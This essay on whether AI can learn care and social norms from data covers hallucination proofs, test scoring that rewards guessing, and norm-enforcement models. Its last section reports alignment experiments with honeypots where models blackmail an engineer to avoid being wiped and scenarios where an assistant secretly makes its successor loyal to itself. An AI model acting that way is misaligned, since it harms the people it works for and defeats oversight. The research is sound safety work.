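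David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morals slide from what is the case to what ought to be, without explaining how the second follows from the first. Civic AI, Audrey Tang and Caroline Green's project on AI systems that communities run for themselves, raises the same difficulty about machines that learn values by watching people. The difficulty has three steps:

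1. A record of behaviour tells a learner only what people have done.
2. Facts about what people have done do not, on their own, entail what anybody ought to do.
3. So a learner with nothing but the record cannot work out from it what it ought to do.

A system that learned only from the three care homes' log of drinks rounds would correctly predict that the next round would probably be missed, but it could not learn from the log that missing a round was a failing.

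But most training data contains much more than behaviour. People write complaints, apologies, inspection reports and letters that begin "Somebody should have gone back to him". Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) note in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* that when people cooperate, the text they produce contains the norms of their relationships, and that systems trained on it will inevitably learn from those norms. A model can learn whom people blame when a resident goes thirsty, which excuses they accept, and what they say to somebody who offers a bad one. It could then predict fairly well which missed rounds would lead to a reproach.

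This makes the record much richer, but Hume's point still applies. When a daughter writes "somebody should have gone back", that is one more fact about what somebody did. A researcher can collect thousands of such facts without feeling bound by any of them. Earp and colleagues, for example, measured which norms a sample of Americans apply to different relationships, and the results predicted moral judgements better than kinship or social closeness did. They insist that their model describes what people expect of each other and does not settle whether those expectations are desirable. The reproaches in a record also conflict. Tronto notes that what people called corporal punishment a generation ago is now more often called child abuse.

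To act on a reproach, a learner has to treat it as a reason for what to do now, not just as a fact about the person who made it. Joining a community does not guarantee this. When a colleague tells Beth off, strictly speaking she learns only that the colleague disapproves, and she could ignore it. Hume's argument therefore does not favor participation over data, because in both cases something besides evidence has to lead the learner to treat the norm as a reason to act.

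In people, that something may be affection, fear or a wish to belong. In a model, developers supply a substitute during post-training by rewarding answers that fit certain judgements in the record over others. The model then tends to act as if those judgements were binding. Earp and colleagues think current systems can only simulate recognising duties to other people. They may be right, but it is hard to think of a test that would distinguish a thorough simulation from real recognition.

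Civic AI tries to avoid the problem by starting "in the middle of things", a phrase it takes from Tronto. A community already committed to looking after its members doesn't have to derive that commitment from facts, and can ask straight away what the commitment requires. This is a sensible way for a community to proceed, but it doesn't explain how an AI system would come to share the commitment.

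### What an upbringing passes on

Most children come to feel bound by much of what their parents tell them, and later decide that some of it was wrong. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, suggests that people who want machines to share human goals should look at how caregivers bring this about.

Developers usually train a system to achieve a goal they set. Gopnik objects that people often don't know their own goals, or have goals that conflict. For example, she would rather write her column than scroll through bad news, but she scrolls anyway. Circumstances also change, so each generation has to invent some goals and values of its own. Caregivers pass on the values of earlier generations, but a parent whose child copied her values exactly would have failed. Caregivers also give children a protected place to experiment, and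 the children may end up rejecting the values they received.

Rousse (2026) reports in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* that Brian Christian thinks AI training has been moving towards something like this. Developers first wrote behaviour by hand, then designed rewards, then had systems learn from demonstrations and from people's choices between answers. Christian also stresses that good caregivers often go against what someone wants at the moment for that person's own good. Training on choices between answers is a doubtful way to teach this, since raters may well choose the answers they want at the moment.

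In *It Takes a Village to Raise a Robot*, the computer scientist Mark Stefik (2026) argues that people acquire their values through cooperative experience, including guidance from teachers, and that they learn this way to choose well when values compete. He thinks regulators overestimate software guardrails, and he proposes deep learning on data from broad and extensive social experiences. Despite the title, this is a proposal for better data, and if it worked, it would suggest that most of what an upbringing provides can be recorded.

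A learner trained on a film of Beth's whole childhood, with every frown and talking-to, would get a great deal that text leaves out, such as the tone in which her father said "fine". It would not get responses to its own mistakes. The film shows what her parents did when she pulled the cat's tail, but a machine may make mistakes that no child ever has. This is a shortage of information, though, and films of many more childhoods would reduce it.

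Her father's frowns worked on Beth because she minded what he thought of her. The learner can see that she minded, but this gives it no reason to mind, and a larger collection would not supply one. Training works without such a reason, because the algorithm changes the model whether or not anything matters to it. This may be no worse than affection as a way of producing good conduct, since many much-loved children still pull cats' tails. The difference is more likely to matter after training, when someone reproaches the system and nobody has arranged for the reproach to change its parameters.

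Revising norms is harder to learn from a record than following them. A record can include past revisions, such as the arguments that persuaded people to stop hitting children, and a model could learn from these how to construct new arguments. But other people have to accept or reject a new value. Parents put up with the risk partly because their child will be a full member of the community, with as much right to change its norms as they have. Few developers would want to give a model that right. Gopnik's argument therefore gives good reason to think that revising norms requires participation, but weaker reason to think that learning existing norms does.

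### Having something at stake

In 1979 the philosopher John Haugeland wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". Rousse places the remark in a tradition of criticism that includes Hubert Dreyfus, Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, and Brian Cantwell Smith. Applied to care, the argument is that caring for Mr Hughes means that it matters to you how he is, and that things matter only to a being whose own life can go well or badly. A computer has no such life, so on this view it does not care for him, even if it brings his tea promptly. Care ethicists tend to accept the first premise, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* describes the theory as giving importance to motivation, emotion and the body.

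Gopnik offers some support for the next step. She describes carers as extending their own interests to include somebody else's, which seems to require that they have interests of their own. But having something at stake is not enough to make someone care well. A carer who fears losing her job has plenty at stake, and she may respond by charting drinks that nobody drank. Rousse points out that caring is morally neutral in itself, since drug cartels care about their business too. Mr Hughes needs somebody who cares about him, and threatening a carer or a machine with penalties would not make either of them do so.

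The claim that a computer has no life that could go well or badly is also open to dispute. Earp and colleagues assume that current AI systems and their near successors are not sentient. They call this the prevailing view but acknowledge that researchers still disagree about it.

The functional reply is that a thirsty person has all the care he requires if a system reliably notices what he needs, sees that he gets it and checks the result. Civic AI takes roughly this view. Its framework does not require AI to feel care, but turns attentiveness, responsiveness and the other qualities of care into requirements that people can check. Machines might even do better than people in some respects. They don't lose patience over a long shift, and Earp and colleagues cite research in which people found AI systems at least as empathetic as humans in some caregiving roles.

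The functional reply seems correct for many needs. A coma patient's lungs clear just as well whatever his doctors feel. Other needs depend on who is helping and why. When Beth spends her break with Mr Hughes, she gives him time she could have kept for herself. Earp and colleagues suggest that attention from a machine may mean less to people because it is so plentiful. But someone ashamed of his problem may prefer a listener that cannot think less of him.

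The reply also works only if a system that cares about nothing can be reliable. A person who wants Mr Hughes to be well will keep looking when the usual remedies fail, while a system trained on what carers usually do might give up once it has tried what is in the records. Tests could show that such a system keeps looking too, in which case the argument from stakes would apply only to people's wish to matter to whoever is helping them.

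### Relational norms in practice

Earp and colleagues distinguish caring about somebody, which means wanting to meet a person's needs for that person's sake, from caring behaviour, which meets those needs for any reason, including pay. Whether people expect the motive too or only the behaviour depends on the relationship.

Earp and colleagues sort relationships by four functions. Under a care norm, people help in response to need, without expecting a particular return. Under a transaction norm, they expect something comparable back. A hierarchy norm covers who may direct whom, and a mating norm covers sex and romance. Each type of relationship combines these differently, so the same conduct can be acceptable in one and wrong in another. A parent's failure to feed her hungry child is much worse than a restaurant owner's refusal to serve a customer without money. Likewise, if a lonely and depressed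 user confides in a chatbot, a reply that they will have to change the subject would be reasonable from a maths tutor but alarming from a mental health screener.

Nurses feed and wash patients because it is their job, and most would stop if they weren't paid, though many also come to care about particular patients. Everybody knows that nurses are paid, so nobody is misled. Earp and colleagues therefore think AI systems may cause fewer problems in professional roles like nursing than as friends or partners, because people expect friends and partners to care about them as well as behave caringly.

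The user of an AI friend also has a relationship, usually a commercial one, with the company that provides it. Earp and colleagues compare this to hiring a nanny. If the parents can no longer afford her, they will prepare the child for her departure, and she may try to soften it herself even though no contract obliges her to. A company that withdraws or alters an AI companion may not have any such concern for the user. After one software update, the companion chatbot Replika stopped returning users' sexual advances. It had followed the relational norms of care and mating, and now followed only the norm of care. Some users reported that the change had harmed them, and some that it had harmed their companion.

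Reminding users of the commercial arrangement would not solve the problem. If an AI friend keeps mentioning that it is a paid service, users may be hurt that it doesn't really care about them. If it seldom mentions this, they may confide things they would never tell a company.

AI care may also change what people expect of each other. Earp and colleagues cite early evidence that people who get immediate help from AI agents come to expect it from humans. Rousse is more worried that people will lose the capacity to care if machines take over the tasks through which they practise it. If a system in the care home spots every full cup, Beth will have less practice at spotting them, and Tronto argues that carers become attentive through practice.

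Suppose the home puts a talking companion in Mr Hughes's room. It learns about the corridor, and every day at four it calls somebody to walk with him. Then the supplier replaces the model, and the new one has no record of this. A carer who was changing jobs would probably have told her successor. The home can get much the same result by requiring notice of changes, a written handover and a named member of staff who checks that the walks continue. Tronto argues that institutions have to make such arrangements deliberately, because they cannot leave the purposes of care and who is responsible for it unspoken, as families often do. The University of Oxford's *Who gets to define care in the age of AI* (2026) describes an initiative that is trying to draw up industry-wide minimum standards for AI in caregiving, which people could hold companies to.

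## Formal results on records, guessing and sanctions

Computer scientists and social scientists have also studied parts of this question with simplified mathematical models, in which they can prove what a learner will or won't learn from a particular kind of record. Some results concern the norm that people should claim only what they have grounds for, and others concern how a community maintains norms in general.

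### Errors from an error-free record

Language models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for one author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues prove that one should expect errors from a model that has learned to predict its training text well, even if every sentence in that text is true.

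The proof compares writing a statement with judging one. A judge must sort a deck of cards, each with a plausible statement on it, into true and false. Half the cards carry true statements, in the proportions in which they occur in real text, and half carry random falsehoods. Any language model can act as the judge, because it assigns every statement a probability. If there are E plausible falsehoods in all, the model accepts a statement when its probability is above 1/E and rejects it otherwise.

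Each kind of sorting mistake has a counterpart when the same model writes:

- **Accepting a false card.** The model gives this falsehood a probability above 1/E, but the card makes up only half of 1/E of the deck. So the model writes the falsehood more than twice as often as it turns up in the deck.
- **Rejecting a true card.** Suppose the true statements that the model rejects make up 20% of real text, and so 10% of the deck. A well-calibrated model will also write statements of the kind it rejects about 20% of the time. Few of these can be true ones, since there are not many true statements and each has a probability below 1/E. Nearly all the rest are false.

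Either way, the writing error is about twice the sorting error. More exactly:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

V is the number of true statements and E is the number of false ones. δ measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between how often accepted statements occur in real text and how often the model writes them. Both V/E and δ are usually small. With birthdays, for example, V/E is small because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Pretraining keeps δ small because a model that wrote accepted statements too rarely could improve its predictions by scaling up their probabilities, and training tends to make that kind of adjustment.

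A model is bad at telling true statements from false ones when no pattern distinguishes them. Misspellings are easy to spot, and well-trained models seldom produce them. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one person's birthday from other people's.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts a model has missed by using Alan Turing's method of counting those that appear only once in the training text. If a fifth of the signatures in a care home's visitors' book belong to people who signed only once, the chance that the next visitor has never signed before is also about a fifth. Similarly, if a fifth of the birthdays mentioned in the training text come up exactly once, about a fifth of the birthdays people later ask about will be missing from it. If the model answers those questions, nearly all its answers will be wrong.

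The full result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of mentions that are one-offs, N is the number of mentions, and E is now the number of wrong answers to each question. With s at 20% and 100 million mentions of birthdays, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18%, less δ. With a million mentions it is under 8%, and with ten thousand the formula guarantees nothing. The formula is therefore more informative about a general chatbot trained on an enormous amount of text than about a small model trained on one home's notes. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can achieve an error rate of roughly s, so the bound is close to the lowest rate such a model could reach.

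The result also assumes that questions come up about as often as the training text mentions their answers, that the answers are independent of one another, and that each question has many wrong answers. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so 2/E equals 2 and the formula is useless. The result further assumes that the text contains no mistakes and that each fact can be stated in only one way. Relaxing these last two assumptions would probably lead to more errors, according to Kalai and colleagues.

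Some familiar errors have other causes. Chatbots are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, although most publications are mentioned many times. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does.

In these proofs, a true statement can count as an error. An earlier proof, in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, concerned statements that a model produces without being asked a question. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, a fact in that framework is whatever belongs to the source of the training text, so a true sentence missing from Wikipedia would count as a hallucination by a model trained on Wikipedia. In the later proof, the errors can be any set of plausible statements,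 so one could count a reply as an error if the community would find it unacceptable. Politeness follows patterns, and Kalai and colleagues list it with grammar among the things that models learn well. A local custom that nobody can explain is more like a birthday, which a model can't work out from patterns.

The proof holds even when the training text includes honest admissions of ignorance, so developers can't remove the errors by adding them. A model that predicts text well will write "I don't know" about as often as the original writers did, and in response to similar questions, but its gaps in knowledge are different from theirs. When a care worker charts "not seen", she is reporting on her own evidence. A model trained on her notes could learn that carers often miss a drink at the change of shift, but it could not learn from this whether it had any evidence of its own about a particular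 cup.

Learning norms of knowledge from accurate text is difficult because the text shows what other people had grounds to say. A learner who imitates them without having the same grounds will break the norm they were following.

A model can avoid the result by abstaining when it would otherwise have to guess, but it then predicts text less well. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that has a list of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds to everything else with "I don't know". The program never hallucinates, but it would be very bad at predicting what people write, since most people don't write like that. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work, therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

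### Why guessing pays

Post-training does reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that it would reduce them further if the tests that developers care about didn't reward guessing.

Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing raises a model's expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. For example, a guess that is 30% likely to be right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0.

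Now suppose a wrong answer loses L points. An answer with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). An examiner who wants answers only from those who are more than 75% confident should therefore set L at 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3, as does the later version.) The 30% guess then scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8, on average.

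| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed | Average score of a 30% guess | Average score of an 80% guess | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found only one that might give any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even that test's marking scheme could score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer containing some invented facts.

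The scoring rule can change which model looks better. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. If only right answers count, o4-mini scores higher. If each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, GPT-5-mini scores about −5 per hundred questions and o4-mini about −56. With instructions that there was no penalty and that it should always guess, GPT-5-mini answered almost every question and overtook o4-mini on accuracy.

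This is why Kalai and colleagues want examiners to state the scoring rule in the question. They tested the idea on four leading models from 2025, with and without a simple precaution: the model answered twice and abstained if it judged its answers inconsistent. Under ordinary instructions, the precaution lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer trying to rank well on a leaderboard would have dropped it. When the question stated a rule equivalent to losing a point for each wrong answer, the precaution raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. The other three models showed the same pattern.

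Stating the rule had only a limited effect on its own. The models generally abstained more as the required confidence rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the precaution. They guessed so much that they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question. Models have improved since, but the experiment is a clear case of a stated norm failing to produce the intended conduct.

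The remedy changes what evaluators reward, but this is weak support for the causal claim about participation. Kalai and colleagues do contrast models with people, who find out after leaving school that making up birthdays is embarrassing. A model that learned from the penalty would also not be learning from data alone, because the penalty is a response to its own answers. But the examiner could be a program with an answer key, and answering twice reduced the models' errors without further training or a community. Answering twice worked because a model's answers already contain some information about how uncertain it is. Pretrained models are often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, as GPT-4 was before reinforcement learning.

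A community may matter more in deciding how confident someone must be before making a claim. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift, and that people seldom state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. Staff in a care home might let a carer who had looked in for a minute record "seemed to enjoy the singing", but not "took his tablet". No scoring formula supplies these standards. A model could learn many of them from text, though perhaps not those particular to this home.

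### Norms as patterns of punishment

The scoring argument assumes an examiner who has already chosen the penalty. Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast (2012) asked how a group can keep up penalties when nobody is in charge of imposing them. Hadfield and the computer scientists Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell restate the 2012 model in an essay on AI and democracy for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

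Group members in this model are self-interested and have no innate wish to behave well. They share a classification, which labels each kind of behaviour as punishable or not. It may come from a court, a council of elders or talk around the fire. Members use it to decide when to punish people who have not wronged them personally, which economists call third-party punishment. Any sanction counts as punishment. If everybody expects the others to punish behaviour labelled punishable, each member does best to avoid it. The resulting pattern is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by departing from it alone, and in this theory a norm is a pattern of this kind.

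Hadfield and Weingast thought punishment was harder to explain than compliance, since people will comply once they expect to be punished. Suppose a resident gains 3 points by pushing in at the tea trolley, each person's disapproval takes 2 points from him, and disapproving loses the objector 1 point in awkwardness. If one person objects, he is still a point ahead and will do it again. If two object, he is a point behind. So an objector wants to know whether anybody will back her up. If she objects only to pushing in and her neighbour objects only to people who take two biscuits, each objects alone and changes nothing, so they need the same list of offences.

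A shared list doesn't explain why anybody would give up the 1 point. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell describe the question as open and mention several possible reasons. People may have an inborn taste for punishing wrongdoers, or they may expect others to punish them if they let an offence go. Hadfield and Weingast suggested that people punish to signal that they still support the arrangement, so that it doesn't collapse.

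On this theory, learning a group's norms requires finding out what members would do if somebody broke them. The written rules are only a clue, as they were for the care homes' drinks rounds. Hadfield complains that most models of norms focus on compliance, where the agent works out what it should do, and leave out the agent's attention to what other people punish.

The theory suits norms that people keep because of what others would say. It suits care less well, because it does little to explain why Beth would sit with Mr Hughes when nobody would blame her for taking her break. The essay's attempt to cover such cases relies on Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", an imagined fair-minded observer by whom people judge themselves. Smith thought a moral person wants to avoid deserving blame, even if nobody will ever blame her.

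The essay makes a similar distinction between competence and compliance. An agent is normatively competent if it does nearly as well for itself, across many possible communities, as an agent that knew each community's norms from the start. It is compliant if it commits few punishable acts, caught or not, beyond those in the community's own equilibrium. A carer who records drinks that nobody drank and never gets caught could be highly competent. Avoiding sanctions is therefore weak evidence that a system will follow a norm when nobody is looking.

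### Silly rules

In the theory, a silly rule is one that a group enforces although breaking it does no material harm. For example, the residents of a care home might all avoid an armchair because it belonged to a woman who died two years ago. The term isn't meant as an insult, and her friends may feel more strongly about this rule than about one that protects their safety. An important rule, such as one against taking other people's food, directly affects how well members live.

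*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) builds on Hadfield and Weingast's model to argue that silly rules can be useful to a group. Members want to know whether others still enforce the rules, because a group in which enforcement has lapsed is a bad place to share food. If people rarely steal, members rarely see anybody punish theft, and enforcement could lapse for months without their noticing. But if somebody tries to sit in Edna's chair every few days, members can regularly see whether others enforce the rule against it. The paper proves that groups with more silly rules achieve higher payoffs when the rules themselves don't directly reduce payoffs.

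*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) looks at whether silly rules also benefit agents that learn by trial and error. Simulated agents foraged for berries, including a poisonous kind that took time to do harm. A taboo on the poisonous berry helped because punishment came sooner than the illness. Adding a taboo on a harmless berry gave the agents more practice at punishing, and they learned to enforce and obey both taboos faster and more reliably. This improved the group's results in the middle stages of learning, even though its members were giving up good berries.

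Both results are about idealised groups, and the proof depends on silly rules having no downside. Real silly rules may have serious downsides, for example if they make newcomers feel unwelcome. Still, the results give some reason to expect that a newcomer to a working community will meet many arbitrary rules.

Arbitrary rules are harder than important ones to infer from general knowledge. A model that has read about many societies can guess that a new one will object to theft, because nearly all of them do and the reason is plain. Nothing it has read about other care homes would let it guess the rule about Edna's chair. The rule resembles a birthday that never appears in the training text, but only loosely, because there are only two answers to whether somebody may sit there, and Kalai and colleagues' formula gives no guarantee about questions like that. However, a group that keeps breaking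 and enforcing silly rules gives a learner more evidence about them than about a rule that nobody breaks.

### Why fixed encodings go out of date

Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell conclude that any effort to collect people's values, laws or norms and encode them in an AI system "will almost surely fail". Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can write instructions that cover every situation an agent will meet.
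2. People fill the gaps in their instructions by working out what their community would accept.
3. The community's norms have gaps as well, since general rules leave hard cases open, and people settle those cases as they arise.
4. What members accept changes over time, and so does what they bother to punish.
5. So an agent that relies on a stored copy of the norms will misjudge what is acceptable.

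Hadfield illustrates the first two steps with a worker who earns a dollar for each box he carries across a room. One day a vase is in his path. A robot trained on the same reward would knock it over, because its training never included a vase. The worker's contract doesn't cover vases either, but he walks around the vase because he can imagine what his employer and everyone else would say.

For the third step, the essay describes an AI agent that chooses suppliers for a large shop. A salesperson's emails contain insults about a racial group or a political party. One community might want the agent to avoid a supplier whose salesperson shows contempt for anti-discrimination law but to ignore remarks about parties. Another might think the shop should disregard a salesperson's opinions, and a third might think any personal abuse should rule out the contract. The agent could not work out which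 of these communities it was in from an instruction to respect democratic values.

The vase example is less persuasive than it used to be. Today's language models are trained on a great deal of text about breakages and angry employers, and most would suggest going around the vase. Text can evidently supply much of the imagination that Hadfield attributes to the worker. The salesperson example is stronger because the answer depends on facts about a particular community at a particular time.

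"Almost surely fail" is still too strong. The argument shows that a stored copy of a community's norms has gaps and goes out of date, but not how soon either will matter. Disapproval of theft has lasted throughout recorded history, while rules about wearing masks changed within months. Developers can also replace the copy.

The essay's own remedy relies heavily on data. It proposes "Model Specification Institutions", whose members a community would choose by democratic procedures, much as it chooses juries. They would keep a document of standards up to date, publish examples of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and run a service that agents could consult about unclear cases. An agent could learn what was acceptable from these sources without anyone correcting it. The argument is therefore against encoding norms once and not checking them again.

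Hadfield and her co-authors do want AI agents to take part in one way, by refusing to deal with people who flout the law. If human partners avoid a business that ignores court orders but AI agents still trade with it, the business has less reason to obey the courts. As agents replace people in more transactions, the norm of obeying the courts could weaken. This reason for participation is separate from how agents learn, and it would hold even if they had learned every norm perfectly from text.

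### What a reprimand adds

The essay represents a newcomer as having beliefs about which norms are in force and updating them by the rules of probability. Li and colleagues' *NormGym* and Wynn and colleagues' *Reading the Room* test how well AI models do something similar. The armchair example shows why some observations are much more informative than others.

Suppose a newcomer has watched a lounge for twenty days and nobody has sat in the chair by the window. There may be a rule against sitting there, or people may simply be in the habit of sitting elsewhere. If either would keep the chair empty every day, she cannot tell which is right from what she has seen, and a hundred more empty days would not help. Even if the habit were a little weaker, so that somebody sat there one day in twenty on average, twenty empty days would favour the rule by less than 3 to 1.

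The next day an agency worker sits in the chair, and a resident tells her to get up. Suppose the chance of such a reprimand is 0.9 if there is a rule and 0.05 if there is only a habit, because somebody might be saving the seat. The reprimand then multiplies the odds in favour of a rule by 18. If the newcomer first thought the two explanations equally likely, she should now be about 95% sure of the rule. If she had given it only a 10% chance, she should now give it 67%.

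Seeing no reprimand would also have been informative. The chance of that is 0.1 under the rule and 0.95 under the habit, so it would have shifted the odds by a factor of 9.5 towards the habit. She needs to see somebody sit down and how people respond. If everybody keeps a norm, she never gets to see this, so a record of conduct alone may reveal least about the norms that a community follows most consistently.

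The newcomer could have learned the rule without sitting in the chair herself or even being in the room. A model trained on the home's communication book gets much the same evidence from an entry like "Told the agency girl not to use Edna's chair". This may even be better evidence, because the note gives the reason, whereas somebody who only saw the resident scowl might have blamed the agency worker's muddy shoes.

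Written records are less helpful in showing that there is no norm. Suppose staff write down one reprimand in ten, whatever its cause. A reprimand in the book still favours the rule by 18 to 1, because the chance of finding one falls by the same factor under both explanations. But if the book mentions that somebody sat in the chair and doesn't mention a reprimand, the odds move towards the habit by only about 1.1 to 1, compared with 9.5 to 1 for somebody who was there and heard no reprimand.

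The age of a record also matters. If a rule like this has a four in five chance of surviving each year, and lapsed rules don't come back, then a ten-year-old note is weak evidence about the present. A reader who is 95% sure that the rule held when the note was written should be only about 10% sure that it still holds. A note from last week would hardly have this problem. The example therefore counts against learning norms from records of compliance or from old records, but not against learning them from data in general.

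Even a good and recent record would miss some norms, because nobody has broken them lately or written them down. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell point out that if the only way to learn a rule is to break it and be punished, even the best learner has to do so. Such a rule would be the clearest case for the causal claim, but these rules are probably uncommon, since a newcomer who is unsure whether a chair is taken can usually ask.

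## Experiments that change the training data

Researchers can test the causal claim by training copies of a model on different text and comparing how the copies behave. If the text changes a model's behavior, and nobody has reacted to anything the model did, the change did not require participation.

### Stories about AI systems

Many texts describe AI systems that deceive their makers or seize power. A model trained on them may learn to associate such conduct with AI assistants, and behave that way itself once a developer makes it an assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by pretraining four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on about 550 billion tokens.

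The researchers trained the first model on ordinary web text. For the second, they filtered out most of what people had written about AI. For the third and fourth, they used the ordinary text and added documents generated by other language models, such as news articles, textbook chapters and film plots, which made up about 1% of the training data. AI systems behaved badly in difficult situations in the third model's extra documents but behaved well in the fourth's, which also explained why the systems had rejected the alternative.

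Tice and colleagues then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and could secretly make it loyal to the assistant's own values instead of the developers'. The made-up documents covered situations like those in 2,671 scenarios, but not the other 1,503, which came from textbooks.

| What the model read | Bad choices in scenarios the documents covered | Bad choices in the other scenarios |
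|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a far larger effect than the filtering, and the effect was just as large in situations the examples did not cover. The bad examples had little effect, perhaps because the web already contains many like them.

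Some of these differences remained after all four models went through the same post-training. When also instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the fourth model chose badly 9% of the time and the first 34%. Oddly, the third model now did better than the first. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may suppress bad conduct more easily when a model has already read a lot about it.

The models are small and well behind the best current ones, and pretraining cost too much for the researchers to repeat each run and see how much the results vary by chance. The test has models choose between two written options, like the workbook part of a care worker's induction. Tice and colleagues describe it as measuring how a model predicts that an AI assistant will behave. Prediction and conduct are closer in a language model than in a person, because a model playing the assistant acts by writing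 whatever it predicts the assistant would write. But these models could not manage long tasks with tools, so nobody knows whether they would have made equally good choices in real work.

### Principles and the reasons for them

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has run related experiments on models that can do such work. Its "constitution" sets out how Claude should behave. Anthropic gives its reasons throughout the document because it thinks explaining them makes training more likely to produce good values.

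Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested how much it helps to include reasons in the training data. They used "honeypots", fictional situations in which a model working on a task has a tempting opportunity to do something seriously wrong. In one, the model handles a company's email and learns that a man called Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Across three honeypots, Claude Sonnet 4 took the bad option 22% of the time.

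The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI system correctly turning down very similar opportunities, which only reduced the rate to 15%. They then trained it on new examples in which the AI system also reasoned about its values while declining, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

A third set of examples did equally well with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. In these examples, a user faced the dilemma and the AI system gave advice, so the training looked much less like the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%.

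The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI systems, written to resemble ordinary pretraining text. In an experiment that started from a higher rate of blackmail, this training reduced the rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) help to explain why reasons have such a large effect. They trained two copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same conversations about cheese, in which the assistant preferred cream cheese to Brie, for example. The conversations did not show whether the assistant preferred certain cheeses because they were affordable or because they were American. Before the cheese training, the researchers had trained one copy on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other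 on documents that explained them by a fondness for American things. After the cheese training, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

The cheese conversations were consistent with two values, just as Ana's sums were consistent with two rules. Text about the reasons determined which value the model applied to new cases, so engineers can do something about this form of the plus and quus problem. The models applied the explanations as intended, although a philosophical sceptic could reinterpret those too.

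Li and colleagues then wrote a document about why an AI system should not do harm to preserve itself, and taught it to two larger open models before training them on examples of good conduct. In tests like the one with Kyle, misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Examples with written-out reasoning alone reduced it only to 48% and 14%. With many more of these examples, Qwen3 did about as well as it had with the document, so teaching the document first may not be necessary but may reduce the number of examples needed.

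Li and colleagues also varied how the document was written. When it contained five rules without explanations, Qwen2.5 sometimes reinterpreted a rule to justify the harm it forbade. Adding explanations cut the rate of this from 20% to 2%, while adding more detailed rules of the same total length cut it to 12%. Similarly, if a care worker knows why she must offer seven drinks a day, and not only that she must, she can see that leaving seven cups out of reach doesn't count.

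These experiments are the strongest evidence that text can teach a model to act on a norm as well as describe it. The models did not have to be caught blackmailing anyone and corrected. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, report a similar result for another kind of conduct. Training on made-up documents about a constitution helped models resist users who tried to trick them into giving harmful help, although the training contained no harmful requests.

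This evidence calls for caution, partly because much of it comes from a developer testing its own methods. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may miss situations in which Claude would still do harm. The good conduct also seems partly tied to the Claude character. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one honeypot when the AI system in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think".

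Developers can directly train a model's stated principles and behavior to match. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes rewarding a model when the two agree, which improved agreement even on categories of request left out of training. But a model can be consistent without behaving well, for example if it says it refuses every request and then does so.

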